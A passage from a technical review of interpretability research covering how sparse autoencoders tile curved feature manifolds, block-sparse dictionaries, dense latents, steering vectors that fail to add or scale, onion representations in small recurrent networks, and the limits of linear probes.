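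The training targets also contained the correct character counts, because Todd and colleagues used each token's count to place it on the helix. The model could therefore learn to count better whatever shape they used. Training with the same counts in a scrambled order along the helix would show how much the shape contributes. If that worked just as well, the improvement would be evidence that the model needs to know the count, but not that it needs to store it on a smooth curve.

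## What do sparse features do to a continuous curve, and does that rescue the picture?

Ten sparse latents cover the curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its character count. Covering a manifold this way, with each latent active on only a small stretch, is called tiling. Tiling gives defenders of the feature-based picture an easy reply to the evidence for curves, because a tiled curve looks like a row of ordinary features. However, the curve does not determine how many features the row should have.

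### Tiling a circle

Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE whose n latents point at evenly spaced positions on it. Suppose only one latent can be active at a time. A point at an angle φ from the nearest latent extends a distance cos φ along it, so the best reconstruction misses the point by sin φ. The nearest latent is never more than π/n away. Averaging sin²φ over that range gives the mean squared error:

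E(n) = 1/2 − (n/4π)·sin(2π/n).

The error is 0.182 with four latents, 0.050 with eight and 0.013 with sixteen. It keeps falling as the dictionary grows but never reaches zero, so there is no correct dictionary size.

If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly. They point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every point on the circle is a weighted sum of one horizontal and one vertical latent. Each axis needs two latents because latent strengths in an SAE can't be negative. These four aren't unique, since rotating them all by the same angle gives another set that works perfectly.

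*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of the first result. If a feature varies in d dimensions and only k < d latents can be active for it, the number of latents needed to keep every error below ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). With one active latent, halving the error takes about twice as many latents for a circle and about eight times as many for a four-dimensional feature.

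Allowing more latents to be active at once makes tiling unnecessary, but a penalty on total strength still favours it. A point halfway between two axes needs a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. When the two nearest latents combine to reconstruct each point perfectly, the average total strength is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with sixteen. The penalty therefore shrinks as latents are added, by the same arithmetic that produces absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a moderate penalty favours adding latents in any number of dimensions. Their proof assumes the best possible strengths for each input, and it doesn't cover designs such as TopK that limit the number of active latents instead.

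### When tiling crowds out rare features

A latent that covers part of a circle isn't available for anything else. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as dividing N latents among the features in the data. The total loss is the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when it gets nᵢ latents.

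One latent fully captures an on-off feature, so the next latent can represent a different feature. But even the hundredth latent used on a curve still improves the reconstruction slightly. If the curve is common enough, that small gain can be larger than the gain from representing a rare feature.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents in the dictionary. When β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a curve.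 With β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the remaining latents all represented the curve.

If real SAEs behave like this, building larger ones is a poor way to complete the list of features. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows the true values of α and β. In published SAEs for Google's Gemma models, a latent's frequency fell with its rank to the power of 0.57 to 0.74, and they suggest from this that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But their own formula sets this power equal to 1 + α, so the same measurements would make α negative over that range, and curves wouldn't crowd out other features.

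Their experiments with artificial manifolds also give some reason for optimism. When every point was the same distance from zero, SAEs kept improving as latents were added, into the dozens on a circle and to at least 10,000 on some higher-dimensional spheres. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it might if a concept could be more or less strongly present, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension, which for a circle is the four-latent solution.

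The encoder probably explains the difference. Suppose a latent becomes active when a point extends more than 0.45 along its direction. It is then active for points within 26 degrees of that direction if they are 0.5 from the origin, but within 77 degrees if they are 2 from the origin, so it can't pick out a fixed stretch of the circle. An encoder that always found the best activation strengths wouldn't have this problem. Michaud and colleagues tested two designs that use thresholds. TopK, which ranks latents instead, might tile the circle more.

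### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* extends the picture's formula to curves and then examines what SAEs do with them in a language model. Its "additive mixture of manifolds" is

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ,

where each m is a point on the manifold of one concept, and only a few of the network's many concepts are present at once. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, this is the original formula. The paper uses the mixture as a working model and doesn't claim that networks follow it exactly.

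Each manifold fits inside a flat space of k dimensions, such as a plane for a circle. An SAE *captures* the manifold if the same small group of at most k latents reconstructs every point on it. Tiling can take two forms:

- In *shattering*, each latent has its own patch of the manifold and the patches barely overlap. The circle with one active latent at a time is an example.
- In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of latents is much larger than k, and many of them are redundant.

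The strict definition of capture allows only two latents, so the four along the axes of a circle don't quite meet it. An ordinary SAE needs at least three latents to represent a circle centred on zero, because their strengths can't be negative.

The paper's recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture succeeds. The dictionary must contain k latents that span the manifold's flat space exactly, no two latents can be too similar, and the reconstruction error must be small. An ideal search for a sparse code will then reconstruct the manifold from those k latents with an error of about the same size. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two latents must be below 1/3. Sixteen evenly spaced latents have neighbours with a similarity of 0.92, so the theorem excludes fine tiling by assumption. The theorem also uses a search algorithm in place of the trained encoder, so it shows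 that a suitable dictionary would work, but not that training would find one. Dalili and Mahdavi's result gives a reason to doubt that training would.

In artificial data with 48 manifolds, four of them present at a time, the SAE captured the manifolds best when it was limited to about four latents. Lower limits spread each manifold over unrelated groups of latents, and higher limits produced dilution.

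The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as colour, temperature, age and year. They reconstructed each concept's manifold from one latent, then two, and so on, each time adding the latent that best explained what was left. If the SAEs had captured these manifolds, the reconstruction score should have levelled off after about k latents. It levelled off only well beyond that, which the researchers interpret as dilution. The latents cannot have negative strengths, which could explain some of the excess, but at most about a factor of two.

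In most of the SAEs, some latents for years responded to a particular last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others indicated the decade. The latents therefore didn't simply divide the century into stretches. This resembles the example of colours and shapes, so a defender could reasonably count it as evidence for the feature-based picture.

### Putting the pieces back together

If several latents share a manifold, researchers need a way to find out which ones belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, since latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. The paper instead looks at which latents are active together, using the Ising model from physics:

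p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together after taking all the others into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should give mostly positive values within a group, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture.

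On Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracked how uncertain scientific measurements were. Negative values alone don't reveal a curve, because separate features for dog breeds would exclude each other too, so the researchers also checked whether each group's activity lay in only a few dimensions. They compared the Ising model with other ways of grouping latents, but only on three concepts with three latents each. They describe regrouping as a workaround. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried similar methods on vision models "without great success" (*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, 2026).

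*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that curved concepts also explain two familiar problems with SAEs. The first is that separately trained SAEs learn different latents. These may be different ways to describe the same manifold. The researchers found some support for this when they compared SAEs of different designs. The individual latents matched poorly, but the SAEs' responses to points on the same manifold were closely aligned.

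This explanation works better for some manifolds than for others. Two sets of eight evenly spaced latents on a circle can be offset by at most 22.5 degrees, so every latent in one set has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with some latent in the other. Studies of random seeds usually count 0.7 as a match, so finely tiled curves should look stable across seeds. Disagreement is more likely when a few latents span a space of several dimensions, because there are many ways to choose them. It's also unclear how many unstable latents belong to continuous concepts, since the unstable latents in GPT-2 tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

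The second problem is that steering with a single latent is often ineffective or brittle. Suppose we want to move an activation vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) on the unit circle. Adding the latent for (0, 1) at strength 1 gives (1, 1), which has turned only 45 of the 90 degrees and is too far from the centre. At strength 3, the vector has turned 72 degrees but is more than three times the correct length. Moving along the circle requires removing the old position as well as adding the new one.

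This would make steering along a curve difficult, but the paper doesn't test whether it caused the failures others reported. AxBench gives a reason to doubt that it did, because one method steered almost as well as light retraining by adding a single learned direction. Dalili and Mahdavi used a group of latents to raise Mistral 7B's probability of naming a month, from 5.6 to 78.7 percent. But they added one vector, and any month counted as a success, so the result doesn't show that moving along a curve works better.

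### Blocks instead of single latents

Another response is to change the tool so that one feature can span several directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train "block-sparse featurizers", which divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each and limit how many blocks are active. The length of a block's contribution indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the contribution's position within the block indicates which value the concept has. A single block can then represent a circle without splitting it into tiles.

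One study compared blocks with ordinary latents by calculating how many bits each needs to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Some of those bits identify which blocks or latents are active. Identifying 2 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 19 bits, while identifying 6 latents out of 3,000 takes about 60, even though both supply six numbers if each block has three directions. But a block uses more numbers than it needs if the concept varies along only one direction. For the vision model DINOv3, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

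This test could have favoured single directions, so it is evidence against treating every feature as one-dimensional. But it is weaker evidence for curves, because blocks would also save bits if separate features often occurred together.

Fel and colleagues also revisited InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons, each of which covers one range of angles. A single block was active at every angle, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the angle changed. Some of the original neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which is consistent with a second circle in the block that completes two loops for each full turn of the curve. The apparent family of discrete features may therefore be a set of readings from one continuous variable.

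In language models, the results are mixed. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar tool on GPT-2 with groups of six directions. A classifier using at most six directions per family identified the member of the family, such as the weekday, with 86.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.9 percent for the best ordinary SAE. Average absorption on the first-letter task was 11.3 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for a BatchTopK SAE. But the groups recovered 98.7 percent of the loss, while ordinary SAEs recovered 99.6 to 99.7 percent, so the groups left three to four times as much unrecovered. One group held days, months, years and seasons in separate regions, and it isn't obvious why these should count as one feature.

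Blocks also have some of the defects of latents. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested them on artificial data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, using settings chosen to suit the data. Some curved features still split between two blocks, and the random seed affected which ones. Every feature fitted into a single block under at least one seed, so none was impossible to capture. Providing exactly as many blocks as features didn't stop the splitting. A new rule that made overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 percent.

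They also found blocks that had merged up to three unrelated straight features. A block that uses three dimensions may therefore contain one three-dimensional concept or three unrelated straight features, which makes the average of three dimensions in DINOv3 harder to interpret.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Some SAE latents are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, even though SAEs are trained to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents come from the SAE or from the network. They removed the space spanned by the dense latents from the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents must come largely from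 the network's activations.

Most of the densest latents came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes a single straight line. We would expect this if the network has a variable that can be positive or negative, since the SAE needs one latent for each sign.

Some of these lines have a clear role. Several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which a model can use at every token. Others near the end of the network promote words starting with a particular letter. One pair correlated strongly with how uncertain the model was about the next token, and removing it lowered that uncertainty. Holding a later normalisation step fixed reduced this effect, which suggests that the model uses the direction to regulate its confidence.

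These results are easier to reconcile with the picture than the name "dense" suggests. A network could give perpendicular directions to a few variables that are always present, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did, and let many rarely active ones share the remaining space. But the picture would then need an exception to its claim that few features are active at once. At the layer with the letter latents, about 100 latents were dense, so on average at least ten of them were active on each token.

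Another group of dense latents is harder to reconcile with the claim that a direction has the same meaning for every input. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and had a language model judge which side the output resembled. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when given examples from other texts. These directions may work like temporary labels for whatever topics the text contains, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is just hard to describe.

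They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. The retraining experiment can't identify these sums, because removing the space would remove them too.

A dense latent is one that is often active, whereas a densely filled manifold is one with values at every position. The weekday circle is rarely in use because most texts don't mention a weekday, but times between the named days can fill the gaps on it. This challenges the claim that each concept is one direction. A straight line may be enough to represent a token's position in a text, but that position is nearly always relevant, which challenges the claim that few features are active at once.

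### Is a curve still a feature?

In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah requires that features add and scale, which still allows a feature to have several dimensions. Each point on a curve then defines a ray from zero. Moving outward along the ray makes the concept stronger, and turning towards another ray changes the concept's value. The curve is something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Someone who wants to detect or promote only one value, such as "Tuesday", can still use one direction, so most earlier evidence from probes and steering remains valid.

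Critics can reply that this keeps the claim that features are directions but gives up the claim that they form a discrete list. Olah himself notes that no ray on such a curve is privileged, so counting each ray as a feature would give infinitely many. He suggests that continuity could help decide whether a curve is one feature or a group of features that occur together. For example, the days of the week might count as one feature if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

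The critics are right that this changes the theory. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features, which has a finite list of features, rules out a circle centred on zero. It requires that no small set of features can cancel out, because otherwise their strengths couldn't be recovered from the activation vector. But if strengths can't be negative, covering a circle takes at least three feature directions in one plane, and three such directions can always be weighted so that they sum to zero.

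The finding that many latents reappear in larger dictionaries doesn't settle which theory is right. If a larger dictionary has sixteen latents spaced evenly around a circle, every direction on the circle is within 11.25 degrees of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. A latent from a smaller dictionary would therefore closely match one of the sixteen, even though the circle has no fixed list of features.

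The rescue works for the weak version of the picture but not for the strong version in its original form. The strong version could still be modified to describe a network's activations as sparse sums of low-dimensional manifolds. Researchers who wanted to certify that a network had no mechanism for deception would then have to examine the regions within each manifold as well as a list of directions. Even this modified version may not suit language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a mismatch, and they propose blocks as one possible unit rather than a universal one.

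### What the wider picture still forbids

The wider picture is still testable because it requires features to add. If a sentence about March also mentions a price, the price can add its own vector, but it can't change the shape of the month circle or move March to a different place on it. If one concept regularly distorted another's manifold, calling both concepts multi-dimensional wouldn't save the picture.

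In Olah's version, a concept's value also must not change when its vector gets longer. A flat spiral centred on zero breaks this rule, because a ray from the centre crosses successive turns, each at a different value. The additive mixture of manifolds has no such rule, and the artificial data used to test it included rolled-up sheets on which the same thing can happen. The two versions are therefore different theories, and a confirmed spiral would count against only Olah's.

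Both versions need a limit on how many dimensions a feature can have. Without one, a defender could call the whole activation vector a single feature with thousands of dimensions, and the theory would fit any network. Engels and colleagues' test for irreducible features helps because it prevents anyone from counting a combination of independent features as one. But neither version sets a limit, so a critic would have to get defenders to agree on one before testing the theory.

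## Do directions keep their meaning when scaled and added?

Even when curves count as features, Olah's version of the picture requires features to add and scale. In his examples, the vector for feedback in an informal style is the sum of the vectors for feedback and informal style, and the vector for an ambiguous reference to Monday is a shorter version of the vector for a clear one. These two rules give precise predictions because they cover strengths and combinations that nobody has tried yet.

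### What would count as a failure

If f is a feature's direction, with length one, then adding αf to an activation vector raises the vector's component along f by exactly α. Arithmetic guarantees this, but later layers can respond in unexpected ways. If the scaling rule holds, a higher α should give more of the concept, or more confidence in it, until the effect levels off. Refuting the rule requires a second, coherent behaviour at a different strength of the same direction. Gibberish at very high strengths doesn't count, because the activations have left their normal range. Olah also allows for features that are only present or absent, and the rule might not apply to them.

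Addition is harder to test, because a later layer may respond to two features in combination. Adding the directions for "red" and "octagon" might make a vision model output "stop sign", even though the sum still means "red and octagonal". A new behaviour is therefore evidence that addition changed the directions' meaning only if it is unrelated to both features.

### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports failures of both rules in common language models. In the first experiment, a single vector v steers the model towards four tasks, depending on how v is scaled. Adding α₁v to the activations steers it towards the first task alone, adding α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. One task is to write answers that another language model judges negative in sentiment. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because answers to ordinary prompts,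 such as a request to describe a weekly visit to the corner shop, tend to be slightly positive anyway.

The second experiment uses two vectors, v₁ and v₂. Each steers for its own task, but v₁ + v₂ steers for an unrelated third task.

Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, using what he calls a KL-regularised likelihood objective. In outline, such an objective is

loss = −ln p(desired answer) + λ · KL,

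where p is the probability that the steered model gives to an example answer, KL measures how far steering has moved the model's predictions from its usual ones, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The penalty discourages vectors that get the desired answer by wrecking everything else. But nothing in the objective favours directions that the model uses on ordinary text.

The first result depends on each strength steering for only one task. If the highest strength produced all four behaviours at once, v might be a mixture of four features with different thresholds. Because the steering is selective, a researcher who tested v only at α₁ would give it a label that was wrong at the other three strengths.

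### How features that add could give the same results

Neither result strictly requires a failure of addition or scaling among the network's own features. Suppose a model has four perpendicular features, f₁ to f₄, each promoting one behaviour, and the behaviour with the highest score wins. Let the steering vector be

v = f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + 4f₄,

and let the four behaviours have scores of α − 1, 2α − 3, 3α − 6 and 4α − 10, while the model's normal behaviour has a score of 0. At α = 1.5, the scores are 0.5, 0, −1.5 and −4, so the first behaviour wins. At 2.5 the second wins, at 3.5 the third and at 4.5 the fourth. Every feature has grown in proportion to α throughout.

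The second experiment has a similar explanation. Let v₁ = 2f₁ + 1.5f₃ and v₂ = 2f₂ + 1.5f₃, and suppose the model performs the task whose feature is strongest. Alone, v₁ steers the model toward the first task and v₂ toward the second. Their sum is 2f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃, which steers it toward the third. The features add linearly, but each vector contains some f₃, too little to determine the task when that vector is used alone.

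These explanations only work if the behaviours compete. An answer can be negative in sentiment and still do most other things, so something in the model would have to suppress the negativity at the other strengths. One could test the explanations by trying to split v into a few directions, each of which steers for a single task at every strength where it has an effect. Such a split would save the scaling rule. The case against the rule would be much stronger if methods that recover known mixtures in the same model repeatedly failed to find one.

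Steering at high strength also weakens the rest of the activation vector, because many transformers rescale the vector to a fixed length before a layer reads it. Suppose the original vector has length 10 and is perpendicular to a steering direction of length one. After steering at strength 5 and rescaling to length 10, the original part has length 8.9 and the added part 4.5. At strength 40, the lengths are 2.4 and 9.7. The eightfold increase in strength only about doubles the added part, but it shrinks the original part by almost three quarters. A behaviour that appears only at high strength may therefore depend on the weakening of the original vector as well as on the added direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) separates changes in the vector's angle from changes in its length, and finds that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine the two.

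### What would make a direction natural?

Defenders of the picture can object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. An optimiser found them by searching thousands of dimensions for vectors with strange properties, and the picture requires only features, not every direction in the space, to have one meaning.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. He sees no reason to consider SAE directions, or differences between average activations, more natural than trained vectors. Trained vectors steer better and do less damage to the quality of the text, and averages of high-dimensional activations are themselves odd objects. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction is critical should define it and show that the definition avoids his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

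The model's representations of the seven weekdays lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, where no day lies. But steering a model more effectively is poor evidence that an intervention matches how the model normally works. Experiments with distributed alignment search showed that the most effective direction needn't be one the model normally uses.

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of different steering vectors can't be distinguished by their effects on the model's behaviour. For example, if later layers ignore a direction n, then v and v + n have the same effect. This also makes Hewitt's first result less surprising. If many vectors work for each of the four tasks, an optimiser only has to find one line from zero that passes through all four families at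 different distances.

A fair definition of a "natural" direction would have to be fixed before the test. If it meant only that the direction adds and scales, no counterexample would be possible. The definition could require that activations on ordinary text vary along the direction by amounts similar to the strengths used for steering. It could also require that copying this variation from one input to another changes the model's behaviour as expected, which would exclude directions that affect behaviour only under steering.

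Another possible requirement is consistency across inputs, which *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) links to reliable steering. But consistency can't be the whole definition, since a trained vector might steer very consistently for four tasks.

The definition must also apply to results that favour the feature-based picture. Some of the best evidence that directions can control a model comes from ReFT-r1 in AxBench, which also used a trained direction. If defenders dismiss Hewitt's vectors just because an optimiser found them, they can't count ReFT-r1 as support.

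Hewitt grants that his constructions don't rule out directions that really are linear, so the weak version of the picture could still be true. But they refute an assumption behind much practical work, that a direction which steers for a concept at one strength represents that concept in general. He therefore recommends that safety researchers expect a network to respond to any intervention in complex ways and rely on thorough evaluations. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the features a network itself uses, because they show which directions an optimiser can find but not whether the network ever uses them.

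### Onion layers in small recurrent networks

A better test of the strong version would examine a representation that a network learned in order to do a task. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes one in gated recurrent units (GRUs). These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector, with learned gates that control how much each new token changes it. They were trained to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. When the input ends, all the information the network has kept about it is in the state vector.

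The smallest networks solved this by giving each token one direction and storing its position as a length. Suppose that token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and each position is stored at a tenth of the scale of the one before. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The first number in (1.01, 0.1) is larger, so the network outputs A. It receives that output as its next input, which lets it subtract (1, 0), leaving (0.01, 0.1). The second number is now larger, so the network outputs B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

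Projecting such a vector onto a fixed direction cannot recover the third token. Changing the first token from A to B changes any dot product by some amount d, while the same change to the third token changes it by only 0.01d, so the first token always obscures the third. The onion representation obeys the addition rule, since the state is a sum of token vectors, but it breaks the scaling rule, because multiplying B's vector by a tenth means that B is in second place rather than that B is weakly present.

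Csordás and colleagues reached this explanation after trying two linear ones. They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, then for one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. To test each idea, they changed the part of the state that should hold the chosen tokens and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

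| Size of the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy on the task | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intervention: one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Intervention: one subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Intervention: onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues ruled out the possibility that their search had missed the subspaces. They trained equally small networks that didn't receive their own output as input, and the same search succeeded on those. In the networks of size 64, a linear probe and a small neural network both failed to read the whole sequence from the state at once, but a probe built to remove the layers one at a time was right about 98 percent of the time. When they removed the learned dependence on position from the onion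 intervention, its accuracy fell to 21 percent.

The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for every position. A successful intervention therefore does not by itself show which representation a network has. Looking at how the gates close helps to tell the representations apart. In a network of size 64, the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale. In a network of size 1,024, they close sharply at different times, which freezes a different part of the state for each position.

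Lack of space probably explains the difference. Giving each combination of nine positions and 30 symbols its own direction would require 270 distinguishable directions in 64 dimensions. The onion representation needs only 30 directions, each at several lengths.

### Evidence from larger models

The onion refutes the strong version for these small networks, but Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn anything similar. They suspect transformers might, because large language models also represent a huge number of features in a limited space. However, an onion can only be read in a fixed order, and a transformer has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector because its attention layers can access any earlier token.

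In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no counterexample from larger models. The circles for weekdays and months don't count as one, because linear probes can read them. Hewitt ran his experiments partly because the onion representation came from networks not obviously similar to language models.

Results with ordinary steering vectors are less dramatic than his. He cites work by Hong and co-workers and by van der Weij and co-workers on the difficulty of steering for several concepts at once, though both groups also found ways to improve such steering. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering on personalised summaries and emails, including with combinations of traits, and found that its effectiveness varied. Partial failures like these are weak evidence against addition,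 because two steering vectors that point in partly opposite directions will partly cancel even when the features behind them add perfectly.

Some recent evidence suggests that a simple geometric map can carry meaning between models. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a language model's activation vector for "France", rotated it, multiplied it by a constant and put it into another model in place of the vector for "Germany". The second model then completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41 percent, compared with 55 percent when the replacement came from the same model. More flexible maps rarely did better. Going from one model to another through a third kept a median of 99 percent of the direct rotation's accuracy.

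Cheng and colleagues provide good evidence that the models share a geometry, but much weaker evidence that this geometry consists of features that add and scale. A rotation preserves sums and relative lengths, so we would expect one to map between models that represented facts with similar sets of directions. But a rotation also preserves circles, curves and onion layers, so the same map would work if both models stored position by length.

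### What a linear probe shows

Much of the older evidence for linear features comes from probes. Information that a linear probe can read may have no effect on the network's output. A linear probe can also read a variable perfectly even when the representation as a whole is curved.

Suppose z varies evenly between −1 and 1, and the activation vector is (z, 5z²). These points lie on a parabola. A linear probe can read z from the first number without error, so it explains 100 percent of the variance in z. The best linear prediction of the activation vector from z gets the first number right but predicts only the average for the second, so it explains only 13 percent of the variance in the activations.

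Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that such readouts can work in a large enough network even without training. A weighted sum of random nonlinear functions of the input can approximate almost any smooth quantity, and a linear probe learns the weights. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Predicting the network's activations from the variables explained only about 20 percent of the variance in the untrained network, compared with 99 percent in a trained network whose weights were kept small.

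Kutluozen and colleagues propose three stricter tests. The first, reverse prediction, measures how well the variables predict the activations. The second checks whether the main directions of variation in the activations are linear functions of the variables, and the third checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. They applied all three to DINOv3, using drawings in which they controlled the positions of people and animals. A linear probe explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 2 percent in an untrained copy of the model.

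The low reverse score shouldn't count against the feature-based picture. Kutluozen and colleagues use it to test a much stronger claim, that a chosen set of variables accounts for most of what the network represents. If a network has thousands of features, a dozen positions should take up only a small share of its variance. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models encoded the positions better, but the positions took up a smaller share of their variance. Variables on curves and rarely active features in superposition also score low on these tests, so a low score can't distinguish the picture from its rivals.

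The transfer test is more relevant, and its result is fairly favourable. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Random functions of the image therefore don't explain the result, and training produced directions that partly kept their meaning when the style changed. These results cover only vision models.

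A working linear probe is therefore only weak evidence for the feature-based picture unless it is also compared with a probe on an untrained network and tested under changed conditions. The picture can still hold when a probe fails, as in the earlier example of three features arranged in a triangle in two dimensions.

### What happens without linearity

Allowing features to be any function of the activations, in case linear tools mislead, would let any algorithm match any network. Sutter and co-workers proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their main conditions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation vector at each layer.

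The proof works because the function can recover the exact input from the activation vector, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and return an activation vector that makes the network give the required answer. The match would be perfect even if the network itself had never computed that variable.

Sutter and co-workers found that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. Their proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, including the first 3,000 or so steps, before the model had started to learn the task.

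Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their match improved roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This suggests that the model may represent the order of the names linearly, an intuition Sutter and co-workers share but say they can't justify formally. They also note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so a linear map can add some information of its own. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

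Testing on new data provides a partial check. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the nonlinear map did badly, which suggests that it had learned about particular names instead of finding a general variable in the model.

The onion hypothesis is nonlinear but still testable, because it specifies in advance how the network stores its variables. For a network of size 64, the onion intervention has about 2,200 adjustable numbers, and the rotation learned in the search for linear subspaces has 2,016 adjustable angles. Extra flexibility is therefore unlikely to explain why the onion intervention raised the success rate from almost zero to 87 percent.

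## Does another unit of analysis pass the same tests better?

Csordás and colleagues could reject the linear account of their small recurrent networks because another account passed an intervention test that the linear one failed. For language models, the main rival to learned latents is the neuron. Bricken and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 that the neuron was the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. Several groups have since tested neurons in ways similar to those that SAEs struggled with, and neurons have done surprisingly well.

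### The network's own dictionary

In many current language models, each MLP neuron multiplies two numbers:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x).

Here x is the vector entering the layer, gᵢ and uᵢ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, which is nearly closed when gᵢ·x is well below zero. The second can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. The layer then adds

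a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

to the residual stream, where each wᵢ is a fixed vector.

This sum has the same form as the feature-based picture's formula for x. GPT-2 Small has simpler neurons, without a gate, but they write to the residual stream in the same way. Each layer's 3,072 neurons write along 3,072 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so they already form a dictionary with more entries than dimensions. If neurons did better than latents on every test, researchers would no longer need to learn a dictionary, but the network would still be computing with discrete units.

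Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the network. But they exist only inside MLP layers. The residual stream, where researchers found most of the curves and train many SAEs, also contains the outputs of attention layers.

### Verb agreement again

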